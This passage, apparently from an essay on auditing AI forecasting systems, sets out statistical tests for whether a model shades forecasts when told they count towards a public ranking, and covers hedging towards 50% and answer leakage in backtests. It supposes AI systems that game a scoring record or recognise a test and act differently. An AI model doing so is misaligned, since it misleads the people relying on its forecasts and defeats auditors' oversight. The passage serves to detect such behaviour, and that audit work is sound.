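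An auditor can also ask an AI system the same question under different conditions. Suppose its forecasts vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The auditor asks each question twice, and one of the two prompts mentions that the answer will count towards a public ranking. Each difference has a variance of 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018, so detecting an average movement of 1 point towards the consensus takes about 140 questions, and the auditor doesn't have to wait for any outcomes. Detecting a 1-point calibration error in forecasts of 70% would take about 16,500 outcomes. The experiment would need more questions if the ranking affected some forecasts more than others.

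This experiment can distinguish strategy from overconfidence, which the record can't. Mentioning the ranking gives the system no new information about the event, so a sincere forecast shouldn't change. But an unchanged forecast doesn't prove honesty, because the system may recognise the test, or it may have learned in training to shade every forecast whether or not a prompt mentions a score.

Training can also distort forecasts when no one is trying to game a record. Alur and colleagues found that AI models tend to hedge towards 50%, for example by giving an event with an 85% chance a forecast of only 60%. They suspect that training on human feedback is the cause. Their system corrects for this with a formula that pushes the final probabilities towards 0 or 1. A company could use a similar step to exaggerate its forecasts, so the auditor should test the model's original forecasts as well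 as the published ones. Access to the code would help even more. Similarly, in *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, transparency about managers' positions and strategies makes reforms such as delayed bonuses effective.

An auditor who runs an AI a thousand times on one question still has only one outcome to check the forecasts against. Detecting a 10-point error in forecasts of 70% takes 165 outcomes. If the forecasts are about the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, collecting that many would take more than 20 years, because the Fed schedules only eight meetings a year.

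Testing the system on past events is faster, but the system may already have access to the answers. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of their search results contained information from after the intended date, despite their efforts to exclude it. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Paleka and colleagues use the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a system is told in 2025 that the question has settled, it can infer that the answer is no, because she wouldn't have turned 100 until 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had settled early in a way that revealed the answer.

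Leaks like these are especially damaging when the auditor is looking for rare failures, because a few leaked answers could hide the misses that would expose an overconfident system. For questions about the next five years, the auditor has to wait for the outcomes, and by then the company will probably have replaced the system that made the forecasts.
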